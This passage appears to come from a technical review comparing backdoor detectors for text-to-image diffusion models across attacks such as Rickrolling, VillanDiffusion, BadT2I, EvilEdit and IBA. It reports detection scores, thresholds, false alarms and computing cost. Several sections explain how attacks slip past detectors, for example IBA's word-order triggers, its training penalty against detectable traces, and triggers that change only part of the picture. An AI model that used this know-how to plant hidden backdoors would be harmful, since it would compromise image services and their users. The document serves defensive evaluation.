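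Chew and colleagues combined PEPPER with UFID. In long prompts, the success rate of the "latte coffee" attack fell from 81% with PEPPER alone to 9% with both. On short prompts, the "beautiful cat" attack still succeeded 30% of the time when CLIP was used to judge the images. They say the combination reduced every attack to zero on these prompts, but this is true only when GPT-4o was the judge.

In this combination, PEPPER rewrites the prompt before UFID checks it, so a successful rewrite removes the evidence UFID needs to raise an alarm. To detect the backdoor, a service would have to run UFID on the original prompt and generate the customer's picture from the rewritten one. A false alarm would then lead to an unnecessary investigation, but the customer would still get a picture. However, the service would again need a threshold, and it would need enough compute to run both methods.

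## Do the detectors work on attacks that change only part of the picture?

Detectors differ most in how well they detect backdoors that leave most of the picture as the user asked. Much of the difference depends on whether a detector assumes trigger dominance, meaning that a trigger overrides the rest of the prompt.

When the trigger is present, a model backdoored with VillanDiffusion generates the target image of a hacker whether the user asks for a cat on a sofa or a cat in a tree, so trigger dominance holds. EvilEdit replaces the cat with a zebra, but the prompt still determines whether the zebra is on a sofa or in a tree. With style and patch backdoors, the prompt also still determines most of the picture.

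UFID depends most directly on trigger dominance, since Guan and colleagues designed it to detect pictures that stay the same when the prompt changes. A patch backdoor breaks this assumption. Suppose two pictures from variants of a clean prompt have a similarity of 0.75, and that similarity is an average over the area of the picture. Adding an identical patch to a sixteenth of each picture raises the similarity to 15/16 × 0.75 + 1/16 × 1 ≈ 0.77. Similarity varies by much more than 0.02 between clean prompts, so UFID would have little chance of detecting the patch.

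T2IShield and, to a lesser extent, DAA also rely on the trigger disturbing attention across the whole prompt, which a trigger that changes only one object is unlikely to do. GrainPS, NaviT2I, BlackMirror and SET don't rely on the trigger overriding the other words.

### Eight attack settings

Zhai and colleagues compared NaviT2I with UFID and the two T2IShield detectors on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They report these AUROCs:

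| Attack | What changes | FTT | CDA | UFID | NaviT2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, whole-prompt | Whole picture | 95.4% | 94.1% | 72.9% | 99.9% |
| VillanDiffusion, "kitty" | Whole picture | 84.8% | 92.6% | 95.7% | 98.9% |
| VillanDiffusion, "mignneko" | Whole picture | 85.0% | 98.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Rickrolling, attribute | Style | 50.3% | 80.2% | 69.1% | 99.8% |
| BadT2I, invisible character | Patch | 51.2% | 62.1% | 47.6% | 97.0% |
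| BadT2I, sentence | Patch | 48.7% | 70.7% | 62.4% | 89.7% |
| Personalization | Object | 63.0% | 68.5% | 64.0% | 99.8% |
| EvilEdit | Object | 51.2% | 57.8% | 42.7% | 85.5% |
| Average | | 66.2% | 78.0% | 69.3% | 96.3% |

On the three whole-picture attacks, FTT averages 88.4%, CDA 94.9% and UFID 89.5%. On the other five attacks, their averages drop to 52.9%, 67.9% and 57.2%. NaviT2I's average drops only from 99.6% to 94.4%.

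Zhai and colleagues conclude that the older detectors perform close to random guessing when trigger dominance fails. This is fair for FTT but understates the performance of CDA, which reached 80.2% on the style attack. A new style affects every region of the picture even though the subject stays the same, so it may disturb the attention maps more than a patch does.

UFID's 72.9% on whole-prompt Rickrolling doesn't fully fit this explanation either, since the trigger replaces the user's entire description. But even when trigger dominance holds, UFID relies on the target pictures resembling one another, and the model can draw a different whale each time.

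The pattern was similar in their tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where NaviT2I averaged 97.0%, CDA 74.4%, FTT 69.3% and UFID 63.0%.

### Five attacks, including one without a trigger word

*Scaling Exposes the Trigger* compares SET with six other detectors, also on Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Attack | FTT | CDA | UFID | DAA-I | DAA-S | NaviT2I | SET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 99.9% | 99.9% | 37.4% | 84.0% | 96.0% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
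| VillanDiffusion | 73.3% | 96.1% | 99.9% | 74.8% | 82.0% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| BadT2I | 72.3% | 99.8% | 28.7% | 87.6% | 97.3% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| EvilEdit | 36.3% | 45.0% | 49.0% | 79.1% | 76.6% | 70.8% | 83.4% |
| IBA | 40.9% | 5.5% | 13.7% | 72.1% | 78.3% | 54.9% | 92.9% |
| Average | 64.5% | 69.3% | 45.7% | 79.5% | 86.0% | 85.0% | 95.1% |

IBA is hard to detect because of the form of its trigger, however much of the picture the attack changes. Wang and colleagues give the example of a clean prompt, "The child drew on big paper at table", and its triggered version, "The child at table drew on big paper", which has the same words in a different order. Masking one word leaves most of the sentence structure intact, which would explain why NaviT2I did little better than guessing. IBA's training also includes a penalty meant to reduce the traces that detectors rely on.

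IBA accounts for most of SET's lead over NaviT2I. Without it, SET would average 95.6% and NaviT2I 92.5%, a gap of 3 points instead of 10. DAA-S would average 88.0% and fall behind NaviT2I. The ranking therefore depends on which attacks the researchers include.

The comparison by Zhai and colleagues doesn't include an attack like IBA. They tried to plant a backdoor in the denoising network with Bible-style prose as the trigger, but it produced the target for only 28.5% of triggered prompts and for 16.3% of clean ones. They suggest that the denoising network may be poor at picking up such features of a text. IBA avoids this problem by altering the text encoder. Its success therefore doesn't contradict their result, but it means defenders can't dismiss sentence-level triggers as impractical.

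### The same detector, different scores

The papers that introduced NaviT2I, DAA and SET each include a comparison in which the new detector has the highest average. A team with no detector of its own in the contest would provide stronger evidence, especially since the three comparisons often disagree about the same detector. Here are some AUROCs from each of them:

| Detector and attack | Zhai and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* |
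|---|---|---|---|
| UFID on VillanDiffusion | 95.7%, 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| UFID on Rickrolling | 72.9% (whole-prompt) | 98.3% | 37.4% |
| CDA on BadT2I | 62.1%, 70.7% | 50.3% | 99.8% |
| DAA-S on BadT2I | Not tested | 61.3% | 97.3% |
| FTT on IBA | Not tested | 94.1% | 40.9% |
| CDA on IBA | Not tested | 81.5% | 5.5% |
| CDA on EvilEdit | 57.8% | 64.5% | 45.0% |
| NaviT2I on EvilEdit | 85.5% | Not tested | 70.8% |

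UFID's own paper adds a fourth figure for whole-prompt Rickrolling, of about 90%.

In every comparison, UFID detects VillanDiffusion, and none of the three older detectors exceeds 65% on EvilEdit. Their failure on EvilEdit is the best evidence that methods relying on trigger dominance miss attacks that change only one object.

Most of the disagreements are too large to be chance variation between prompts. With 500 clean and 500 triggered prompts, sampling error would usually move an AUROC by only three or four points either way. But results can vary much more between backdoored models. A test on a thousand prompts can measure a detector's performance on one model precisely and still poorly predict its performance on other models from the same attack family.

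Some of the disagreement arises because the researchers set up the attacks differently. Wang and colleagues used the object-swapping version of BadT2I, while Zhai and colleagues used the patch version. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* describes BadT2I only as an attack that uses poisoned data, so the 99.8% it reports for CDA may be for a version that is easier to detect.

This explanation is less convincing for Rickrolling. In the tests by Zhai and colleagues, FTT scored 95.4% on the whole-prompt version of the attack and 50.3% on the attribute version. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* reports 99.9% for FTT, which suggests that it used the whole-prompt version. That version should be easier for UFID to detect, so UFID's score of 37.4% remains hard to explain.

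The clean prompts also matter. In most of these tests, they covered the same range of subjects as the triggered ones.

For EvilEdit, however, *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* used 500 captions on any subject as the clean group and 500 captions containing "cat" as the triggered group. A detector could get a high AUROC by distinguishing captions about cats from captions about kitchens and buses, without reacting to the trigger. The mismatch could also lower the AUROC of a detector that rated cat captions as especially normal. Zhai and colleagues avoided the problem by taking both groups from captions containing "cat". SET's 83.4% on EvilEdit would be more convincing if the test had included cat captions without the trigger.

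Another possible cause is triggers that fail. The other two papers left failed triggers out of their EvilEdit tests, but *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* mentions no such filtering in its account of the EvilEdit prompts. If a share q of the triggered prompts fail and their scores look like those of clean prompts, the AUROC becomes

AUROC with failures = (1 − q) · AUROC on successful triggers + q · 50%

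If 40% of triggers fail and the detector scores at chance on those, an AUROC of 85.5% on successful triggers falls to 71.3% overall. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* reports 70.8% for NaviT2I on EvilEdit, so failed triggers left in the test set could explain the entire drop. EvilEdit is less reliable on MS-COCO captions, which makes a 40% failure rate plausible, but the match could also be a coincidence.

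The researchers also ran the older detectors with different settings. Wang and colleagues gave UFID 15 variants of each prompt, while Zhai and colleagues used four pictures per prompt. More variants should give a steadier score, which may help explain why UFID reached 98.3% on Rickrolling in one paper and 72.9% in the other. Guan and colleagues also used four variants and still got about 90%, but they tested it on much narrower sets of captions.

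CDA's results can also vary with its training data, because its classifier learns from triggered prompts. Wang and colleagues used a classifier they had already trained. A classifier trained on BadT2I prompts might detect that attack far better than one trained on Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion.

The high scores on BadT2I in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* are still somewhat suspicious, because CDA, DAA-S, NaviT2I and SET measure different things and yet all scored above 97%. Either this backdoor was unusually easy to detect, or the clean and triggered prompts differed in some way besides the trigger. These scores are not evidence that the detectors can handle every version of BadT2I.

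### Scores far below 50%

CDA's AUROC of 5.5% on IBA means that it rated the clean prompt as more suspicious in 94.5% of random pairs of one clean and one triggered prompt. Its scores separated the two groups well, but in the wrong direction. Reversing them would give an AUROC of 94.5%, slightly better than SET's 92.9%.

A defender doesn't know which backdoor, if any, is in the model, so they can't tell whether to reverse CDA's scores. Reversing them on Rickrolling would turn CDA's 99.9% into 0.1%.

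CDA treats similar attention maps as a sign of a trigger. If IBA's sentence structure or its training penalty made the maps more distinct than those of a typical clean prompt, CDA would rate the triggered prompts as safer than clean ones. This is only a guess, and the effect may not hold for IBA in general, because CDA scored 81.5% on the same attack in tests by Wang and colleagues.

UFID's 28.7% on BadT2I is also a reversed signal. Pictures from triggered prompts tended to be more varied than those from clean prompts, but UFID flags prompts whose pictures vary less. Zhai and colleagues found a similar reversal when they used neuron coverage alone to detect BadT2I, with an AUROC of 31.9% for the invisible character and 35.0% for the sentence trigger. They explain that some triggered prompts raise a model's neuron coverage while others lower it.

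One possible remedy is to flag unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones. Suppose most clean prompts score between −1 and 1, Rickrolling prompts score around 3, and IBA prompts score around −3. A detector that flags only scores above 1 would miss IBA, while one that also flags scores below −1 would catch both attacks. But the second cut-off would also flag some clean prompts. If each cut-off flags 5% of clean prompts, the total false-positive rate is 10%.

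SET already works somewhat like this, because it measures distance from the centre of the clean prompts in any direction. But its AUROC of 14.3% with a different choice of denoising steps shows that its signal can still be reversed.

### Beyond Stable Diffusion 1.4

All three main comparisons use Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the base model. This makes the detectors easier to compare, but leaves unclear how much their success depends on that model's design.

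Wang and colleagues tested whether DAA works on other models without retraining. They moved a text encoder with a Rickrolling backdoor from Stable Diffusion 1.4 into version 1.5 and into Realistic Vision V6, a heavily fine-tuned model. DAA-S stayed above 90% and DAA-I above 80%, with a small drop on Realistic Vision. The results are encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because the backdoored text encoder was the same each time and all three models use the same kind of denoising network.

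Zhai and colleagues went further by testing Rickrolling on Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose denoising network is a transformer. T2IShield could not run because it needs attention maps from the older U-Net. The other two detectors had these AUROCs:

| Rickrolling version | UFID | NaviT2I |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-prompt | 48.3% | 99.9% |
| Attribute | 54.5% | 82.8% |

Zhai and colleagues attribute UFID's failure to Stable Diffusion 3.5's sensitivity to changes in the prompt. If adding a phrase alters even the triggered pictures, the similarity that UFID relies on disappears. NaviT2I still detected the whole-picture attack almost perfectly, but it was again worse at detecting the style attack, which changes only part of the picture. Its score on that attack was 17 points lower than on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

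Rickrolling alters the text encoder, so these results don't show whether NaviT2I can detect a backdoor in the transformer. A version of EvilEdit or BadT2I for Stable Diffusion 3.5 would be a harder test, because NaviT2I measures changes inside the denoising network and its weakest result on the older model was against EvilEdit.

DAA may be harder to transfer to new model designs, because a different text encoder may have no equivalent of CLIP's end-of-prompt token. Its results were fairly stable when Wang and colleagues varied the number of denoising steps from 10 to 200. But DAA-S uses the first six steps, so it can't work unchanged on a model that generates an image in four.

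## How much must the defender know about the attack?

A defender usually doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor, or which one. A detector can still rely on prior knowledge. Researchers may have used triggered prompts from known backdoors to train the detector or choose its threshold, and it may need a reference set of clean prompts from the defender. It is also based on some assumption about how a trigger behaves.

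| Detector | Triggered prompts | Clean prompts | Assumption about the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTT | 3,000, to choose the threshold | 3,000 | The trigger makes the attention maps alike |
| CDA | 3,000, to train the classifier | 3,000 | The maps vary as they did for the training triggers |
| DAA | Prompts from 20 backdoored models | The same prompts without triggers | The end-of-prompt token's map changes unusually slowly |
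| GrainPS | None | 1,000 | The trigger works next to an object word |
| UFID | None | 20 | The target survives when the prompt gets extra words |
| BlackMirror | Some, to choose the threshold | None | The target is an object, a patch or one of six styles |
| NaviT2I | None | A limited number | Masking one word other than a stopword causes a strong reaction |
| SET | None | 1,000 | The trigger changes the response to scaled attention |

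Triggered prompts are the hardest of these to get. A defender could plant a published backdoor in a spare copy of Stable Diffusion and collect as many examples as needed, but that is a lot of work for a small company and wouldn't produce examples of unpublished attacks.

Prompts are easy to collect, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't be sure they are clean. Words such as "kitty" and "coffee" have served as triggers, and both appear in ordinary captions. A few triggered prompts in the reference set may do little harm. In the earlier NaviT2I example, clean scores averaged 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, which put the threshold at 1.86. If five of 1,000 reference prompts contained a trigger and scored 4.0, the threshold would rise only to about 1.93.

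Making an assumption about the trigger takes the defender no effort, but an attacker can read about the assumption and design a trigger that violates it. Collecting more of the usual prompts wouldn't prevent this.

### New triggers and new families

In the main T2IShield test, the detectors faced new triggers and targets from familiar attack families. This test is easier than it may seem, because Wang and colleagues trained all the Rickrolling backdoors with the same loss and settings, and all the VillanDiffusion backdoors on the same face dataset with add-ons of the same size. Replacing "latte" with "kitty" changes the word that activates the backdoor, but the training still alters the same part of the model in much the same way. A detector can learn the traces of a particular training method and recognise them when the trigger changes. A new family may alter another part of the model and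 leave different traces, or none that the detector measures.

Wang and colleagues also prepared each detector on one family, by choosing FTT's threshold or training CDA's classifier, and tested it on the other.

| Detector | Prepared on | Rickrolling: precision | Recall | F1 | VillanDiffusion: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTT | Rickrolling | 99.7% | 93.8% | 96.7% | 86.4% | 71.0% | 77.5% |
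| FTT | VillanDiffusion | 91.4% | 98.3% | 94.7% | 63.3% | 98.2% | 76.9% |
| FTT | Both | 92.5% | 97.8% | 95.0% | 66.1% | 95.8% | 78.0% |
| CDA | Rickrolling | 96.1% | 88.5% | 93.0% | 75.9% | 83.8% | 79.0% |
| CDA | VillanDiffusion | 98.9% | 67.6% | 79.7% | 74.9% | 90.0% | 81.5% |
| CDA | Both | 96.6% | 85.8% | 90.8% | 80.2% | 95.0% | 86.9% |

CDA performs worse on attack families it was not trained on. When it is trained only on VillanDiffusion, it catches 67.6% of triggered Rickrolling prompts, compared with 85.8% when trained on both. When it is trained only on Rickrolling, its F1 on VillanDiffusion drops from 86.9% to 79.0%.

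Wang and colleagues suggest that FTT may generalise well because it needs no training. They cite its F1 of 94.7%, against 79.7% for CDA, when the detectors were prepared on VillanDiffusion and tested on Rickrolling. When the detectors were prepared on Rickrolling and tested on VillanDiffusion, CDA scored 1.5 points higher.

A better argument for FTT, from the same table, is that it holds up better against a new family of attacks. Compared with preparation on both families, preparation on only one lowers FTT's F1 on the other by less than a point in either direction, but lowers CDA's by 11 points in one direction and 8 in the other. FTT's F1 averages 86.1% over the two cross-family tests and CDA's averages 79.4%, whereas CDA scored higher in the main test. This is probably because FTT has only one number to choose, while CDA's classifier weighs the 210 distinct entries of a 20 × 20 matrix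 and so has far more ways to adapt to the peculiarities of one attack.

With a threshold chosen on Rickrolling alone, FTT misses 29% of triggered VillanDiffusion prompts, compared with 4% when the threshold is chosen on both attack families. F1 barely changes because precision rises by about 20 points. The threshold therefore does not transfer well for a defender who mainly worries about missed triggers.

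Both of these families were also designed to override the rest of the prompt. In their later DAA tests, Wang and colleagues ran T2IShield on a wider range of attacks, keeping FTT's threshold at 2.5 and using a CDA classifier that they had already trained:

| Attack | FTT, F1 | FTT, AUROC | CDA, F1 | CDA, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 96.9% | 100.0% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| VillanDiffusion | 80.0% | 88.9% | 88.0% | 95.8% |
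| EvilEdit | 7.8% | 57.1% | 1.7% | 64.5% |
| BadT2I | 22.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% | 50.3% |
| IBA | 0.7% | 94.1% | 0.0% | 81.5% |

Assuming the classifier was the original one, this is close to a proper test on new attack families, and both detectors fail it. On EvilEdit and BadT2I, their measurements barely differ between clean and triggered prompts. On IBA, CDA's cut-off is in the wrong place, the same problem FTT has.

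DAA's training prompts included all five families, but Wang and colleagues also trained it on one family at a time. DAA-S did best after training on Rickrolling or VillanDiffusion alone, averaging 90.3% AUROC in both cases, compared with 87.7% after training on all five. They report only AUROC for this experiment, so it shows that a window of denoising steps chosen on one family can suit others, but not whether a threshold chosen on one family would.

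In the NaviT2I paper, Zhai and colleagues argue that T2IShield's accuracy tests unrealistically assume the defender knows the type of backdoor. This criticism is slightly unfair to the main T2IShield test, which uses one FTT threshold and one CDA classifier for both backdoor families, so the defender needn't know which of the two is present. But the test does assume that the backdoor belongs to one of them, and later results show how much T2IShield's accuracy depends on that assumption.

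### Good rankings and bad decisions

Zhai and colleagues' alternative is to set the threshold from clean prompts alone, as SET and UFID also do. This removes the need for triggered examples, but the threshold can still end up in the wrong place. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* reports both AUROC and accuracy for SET and NaviT2I:

| Attack | SET, AUROC | SET, accuracy | NaviT2I, AUROC | NaviT2I, accuracy |
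|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 99.6% | 97.9% | 99.9% | 88.2% |
| VillanDiffusion | 99.6% | 96.9% | 99.5% | 93.2% |
| BadT2I | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.9% | 93.1% |
| EvilEdit | 83.4% | 65.1% | 70.8% | 61.2% |
| IBA | 92.9% | 64.9% | 54.9% | 52.1% |

SET has its largest lead over the other detectors on IBA, but its accuracy there is only 64.9%. If the clean and triggered scores followed bell curves of equal width, its AUROC of 92.9% would allow an accuracy of about 85% with the best threshold. The same calculation for EvilEdit gives about 75%, compared with the 65.1% that SET achieved.

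The two IBA figures also limit what kind of errors SET can have made. Let r be its recall and f its false-positive rate. With equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, the accuracy is (1 + r − f)/2, so 64.9% means that r is about 30 points higher than f. Now take a clean prompt that SET flagged and a triggered prompt that it let through. The clean one must have had the higher score, so SET ranked this pair the wrong way round. Such pairs make up a share f(1 − r) of all pairs, and an AUROC of 92.9% leaves room for at most 7.1% wrongly ranked pairs:

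f(1 − r) ≤ 0.071

Both conditions can hold only if SET either caught no more than about 42% of the triggered prompts or flagged at least 58% of the clean ones. The first is more likely because SET is trained to keep most clean prompts inside the sphere. In that case, a defender using SET as published would miss more than half of the IBA prompts.

For example, suppose a detector sets its threshold at the highest score among ten clean reference prompts, and ten new clean prompts get the same ten scores.

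| Prompts | Scores | Flagged above 8 | Flagged above 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten clean | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Ten triggered | 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 9, 9, 9 | 3 | 10 |
| Accuracy | | 65% | 95% |

The triggered prompt scores higher in 93 of the 100 pairs of one clean and one triggered prompt, so the AUROC is 93%. But one odd clean prompt has pushed the threshold up to 8, where the detector catches only three of the ten triggers. A threshold of 4.5 would catch all ten, with one false alarm.

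The defender can't find this better threshold from the clean scores alone. They have a gap between 4 and 8, but that could just as well be because the reference set is small. The defender needs the triggered scores to learn that most triggers fall in the gap. If another attack's triggers all scored above 10, the threshold of 8 would be better.

UFID provides a real example. Wang and colleagues compared it with DAA, setting UFID's threshold at 0.776 using 3,000 clean prompts from DiffusionDB. UFID ranked VillanDiffusion prompts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.4%, but its F1 was only 65.7%. By the same reasoning about wrongly ranked pairs, it must have missed about half of the triggered prompts while flagging hardly any clean ones.

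A threshold can also be too low, which causes false alarms. In Zhai and colleagues' own tests, NaviT2I had an AUROC of 99.9% on whole-prompt Rickrolling but an accuracy of 91.2%. Raising the threshold improved the accuracy, so its mistakes were mainly false alarms. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the AUROC for the same attack was also 99.9%, but the accuracy was 88.7%.

Even triggered examples from the right attack family don't guarantee a good threshold. DAA-S was trained on IBA prompts and ranked new ones with an AUROC of 97.5%, but its F1 was 66.7%. It uses one threshold for all five families, which may not suit IBA. A separate threshold for each family would help only a defender who already knew which family was in the model.

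### Settings chosen on known attacks

A detector that learns only from clean prompts still has many settings that its designers chose beforehand. The designers chose NaviT2I's multiplier and most of SET's settings by comparing results on known attacks. Both detectors therefore still rely on knowledge of attacks, though in their design rather than in fitting the threshold.

These choices can matter as much as the threshold. The 200 extra clean prompts that halved SET's AUROC also cut its average accuracy from 84.8% to 62.1%, and a defender with no triggered prompts could not detect the drop.

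DAA-S has a similar problem with c, the number that controls how strongly tokens influence one another. The ablation results for the default value of 1 match those of the main test, so Wang and colleagues seem to have compared values of c on the test prompts. They chose 1 because it gave the highest AUROC. Setting c to 5 raises the average F1 from 79.5% to 81.9% and the F1 on IBA from 66.7% to 80.3%, so it might have been the better choice for someone who has to accept or reject prompts.

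### Withholding whole families

The way to find out how much a detector depends on known attacks is to keep some families away from its designers until they have fixed every setting. With the five families in the SET comparison, this could work as follows:

1. Set one family aside, including all its versions. BadT2I's patch attack, for example, shouldn't help to choose settings for a test on its object-swapping attack.
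2. Use the other four to choose the layers, denoising steps, number of clean prompts and rule for setting the threshold.
3. Freeze all these choices. The detector may still run clean prompts through the suspect model to calculate its threshold, because a real defender could do the same.
4. Test it on several models with backdoors from the withheld family, and report recall and the false-positive rate at the frozen threshold as well as AUROC.
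5. Repeat the procedure until each family has been the withheld one.

If recall fell sharply on new attacks but AUROC stayed high, the detector's score would still separate triggered prompts from clean ones, and researchers would need a better way to set the threshold. If AUROC also fell sharply, changing the threshold would not fix the detector.

Such a rotation would still somewhat favor the detector. SET's designers knew about IBA and built their detector with triggers of that kind in mind. Leaving IBA out of the tuning wouldn't remove that advantage. A stricter test would have another team run the frozen detector on attacks published after its release.

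## False alarms and computing cost

On a public service, a false alarm usually means refusing someone's ordinary prompt. Papers on detectors often report precision and recall but not the false-positive rate. If a test has equal numbers of triggered and clean prompts, readers can calculate the rate from precision and recall.

Suppose there are N prompts of each kind. A detector with recall r catches rN triggered prompts. If its precision is p, those prompts make up a share p of all the alarms, so there are rN/p alarms in total and rN/p − rN of them are false. Dividing by the N clean prompts gives

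false-positive rate = r(1 − p)/p

The formula gives these rates for VillanDiffusion:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTT | 66.1% | 95.8% | 49% |
| CDA | 80.2% | 95.0% | 23% |
| UFID, faces | 92% | 95% | 8% |
| UFID, Pokémon | 91% | 93% | 9% |
| GrainPS | 94.2% | 92.0% | 6% |

The GrainPS test was balanced, and the UFID test by Guan and colleagues seems to have been balanced too. For T2IShield, Wang and colleagues report totals of 3,000 triggered and 3,000 clean prompts but no breakdown by attack. If they tested each attack with half of the triggered prompts and all 3,000 clean ones, the false-alarm rates for FTT and CDA would be about 25% and 12%.

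False alarm rates also vary between triggers. If the tests were balanced, FTT flagged 32% of clean prompts on the "kitty" model and 64% on the "mignneko" model, while CDA flagged 11% and 29%. On Rickrolling, the averages were 8% for FTT and 3% for CDA.

Accuracy on a balanced test also limits the false-positive rate, because that rate and the rate of missed triggers add up to 2 × (1 − accuracy). In *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, UFID was 99.8% accurate on VillanDiffusion, so it flagged at most 0.4% of the clean prompts. UFID's own paper implies a false-positive rate of 8% or 9%, and *BlackMirror* found a rate of about 50% across a range of attacks. A service that uses UFID could therefore flag few or many of its customers' clean prompts, depending on where the threshold falls.

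By the same reasoning, SET flagged at most 6% of clean prompts on VillanDiffusion, 4% on Rickrolling and 1.4% on BadT2I. For DAA-S, Wang and colleagues report an F1 of 96.5% on VillanDiffusion, which implies a false-positive rate of at most 7%. On a balanced test with perfect recall, F1 is 2/(2 + f), where f is the false-positive rate, and if any triggers were missed, f would have to be lower to give the same F1.

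### NaviT2I's false alarms

If clean scores followed a bell curve, 11.5% of them would be above NaviT2I's threshold of 1.2 standard deviations over the clean average.

The accuracy figures from Zhai and colleagues make it possible to check this. On whole-prompt Rickrolling, where nearly all of NaviT2I's errors were false alarms, its accuracy of 91.2% means that the two error rates add up to 17.6%. The same calculation works for the other multipliers they tried on this attack:

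| Multiplier | Expected from a bell curve | Derived from the accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 14% | About 20% |
| 1.2 | 11.5% | About 17% |
| 1.5 | 7% | About 13% |

More clean prompts had high scores than a bell curve would predict, and the gap matters more as the threshold rises. But on VillanDiffusion's "mignneko", NaviT2I was 98.9% accurate, so it flagged at most 2.2% of clean prompts. With 500 clean prompts in each test, the measured rate would rarely differ by chance from a true rate of 11.5% by more than three points. A service that wants a particular false-positive rate should therefore measure the rate on its own model instead of estimating it from a bell curve.

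### When triggers are rare

Triggered prompts are probably far rarer on a real service than in these tests. Suppose a model has a VillanDiffusion backdoor and receives 10,000 prompts, of which 10 contain the trigger and 9,990 are clean.

| Detector | Triggered prompts flagged | Clean prompts flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTT | 9.6 | 4,908 | 0.2% |
| CDA | 9.5 | 2,343 | 0.4% |
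| UFID, faces | 9.5 | 825 | 1.1% |
| GrainPS | 9.2 | 566 | 1.6% |

CDA still catches 95% of the triggers, but someone who reviewed its alarms by hand would go through about 250 of them to find each real one. In general, if a share π of prompts contain a trigger, the share of alarms that are real is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

In the balanced test, where π is 0.5, this gives CDA's published precision of 80%. If the model has no backdoor, every alarm is false.

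Customers would notice the false alarms too. If each prompt had an independent 11.5% chance of being refused, someone who entered ten prompts would have a 71% chance of at least one refusal. But people tend to repeat and adjust their prompts, so the refusals would probably cluster. Someone whose usual style of prompt is the kind the detector flags might face refusals constantly, while others never see one.

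### Which clean prompts get flagged

The best evidence concerns prompt length. On the longer Flickr captions, NaviT2I detected the attribute version of Rickrolling with 83.3% accuracy and an AUROC above 99%. Given both figures, it must have either flagged at least 30% of the clean captions or missed at least 30% of the triggered ones. False alarms are the more likely explanation, given how length affects its scores. On the original captions, its false-positive rate for this attack was at most 16.4%.

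For other kinds of prompt, the best way to predict false alarms is to look at what each detector measures. FTT should be prone to flagging a prompt like "portrait, soft light, highly detailed", which names one subject and some qualities of the whole picture. No word has a region of its own, so the attention maps may look alike even without a trigger. UFID may flag a request for a famous painting, since the model could draw much the same picture whatever phrase UFID adds. GrainPS is more likely to flag unusual compounds, where the image model and BERT give different measures of how much one word changes another.

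With SET, false alarms depend most on the reference set. A list of art styles or a prompt in Spanish could fall outside the sphere if the set contains only English photo captions. A service should therefore use its own customers' prompts as the reference set.

### Thresholds for a busy service

If one prompt in 1,000 contains a trigger, the false-positive rate has to be about 0.1% or lower for at least half of the alarms to be real. At 0.1%, a service that receives a million prompts a day would still raise about 1,000 false alarms daily. If the scores of clean prompts follow a bell curve, a 0.1% rate requires a threshold 3.1 standard deviations above their average, far above the 1.2 that NaviT2I uses.

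The next table estimates how many triggers NaviT2I would still catch at stricter thresholds, assuming that clean and triggered scores follow bell curves of equal width:

| Attack | AUROC | Recall at 11.5% false positives | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, whole-prompt | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98% | 90% |
| BadT2I, invisible character | 97.0% | 93% | 63% | 33% |
| EvilEdit | 85.5% | 62% | 20% | 6% |

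These are rough estimates, and the Rickrolling results have already shown that the assumption isn't quite right. In the first recall column, though, they imply accuracies of 91% on BadT2I and 75% on EvilEdit, fairly close to the measured 91.4% and 71.7%. Even a detector with an AUROC of 97% could miss two thirds of the triggers at a threshold that keeps false alarms tolerable for a busy service.

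Existing tests are also too small to confirm such a low rate. If a detector flags none of n clean prompts, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3/n with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would therefore take 3,000 clean prompts with no false alarms. A perfect result on the 500 clean prompts in a NaviT2I test would only rule out rates above 0.6%. *BlackMirror*'s perfect score on one personalization backdoor came from about 25 clean prompts, so the true rate could be as high as 11%.

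### What the running times include

Zhai and colleagues timed the detectors on 100 prompts with an RTX 3090 graphics card, using 50 denoising steps per picture. T2IShield's two methods, FTT and CDA, took 7.4 and 7.5 seconds per prompt, UFID took 33.0 and NaviT2I took 1.2. They conclude that NaviT2I needs only 16.7% of T2IShield's time.

That comparison holds for a prompt the service refuses. Almost all of T2IShield's 7.4 seconds goes to generating the picture, which the customer wants anyway. On a slower RTX 3080, Wang and colleagues measured 14.0 seconds for the picture, 0.009 for FTT and 0.036 for CDA. If the prompt passes, T2IShield adds a few hundredths of a second at most. NaviT2I's check takes 1.2 seconds, and the picture then takes another 7.4, for a total of about 8.7.

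NaviT2I saves time only when it refuses a prompt, because the service then doesn't generate the picture. It would have to refuse about one prompt in six to make up for the time spent checking all the others. If triggers are rare, nearly all of those refusals would be false alarms that deny pictures to innocent customers.

DAA can refuse a prompt early, and its first few steps also serve as the start of the picture. On an RTX 4090, Wang and colleagues measured detection times of 0.32 seconds for DAA-I, 0.41 seconds for DAA-S and 3.2 seconds for FTT. Most of DAA's time is spent on steps needed to generate the picture anyway. DAA-I's own calculation takes 0.27 milliseconds, and DAA-S's takes 39 milliseconds.

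Counting denoising steps avoids the differences between graphics cards. This table assumes pictures of 50 steps and prompts with six tokens besides stopwords:

| Method | Steps before a decision | Extra steps if the prompt passes | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GrainPS | 0 | 0 | Text processing only |
| DAA-I | 5 | 0 | Under 0.001 s |
| DAA-S | 6 | 0 | 0.04 s |
| FTT | 50 | 0 | 0.01 s |
| CDA | 50 | 0 | 0.01 to 0.04 s |
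| NaviT2I | 7 | 7 | 1.2 s |
| SET | 30 | 25 | About 4 s |
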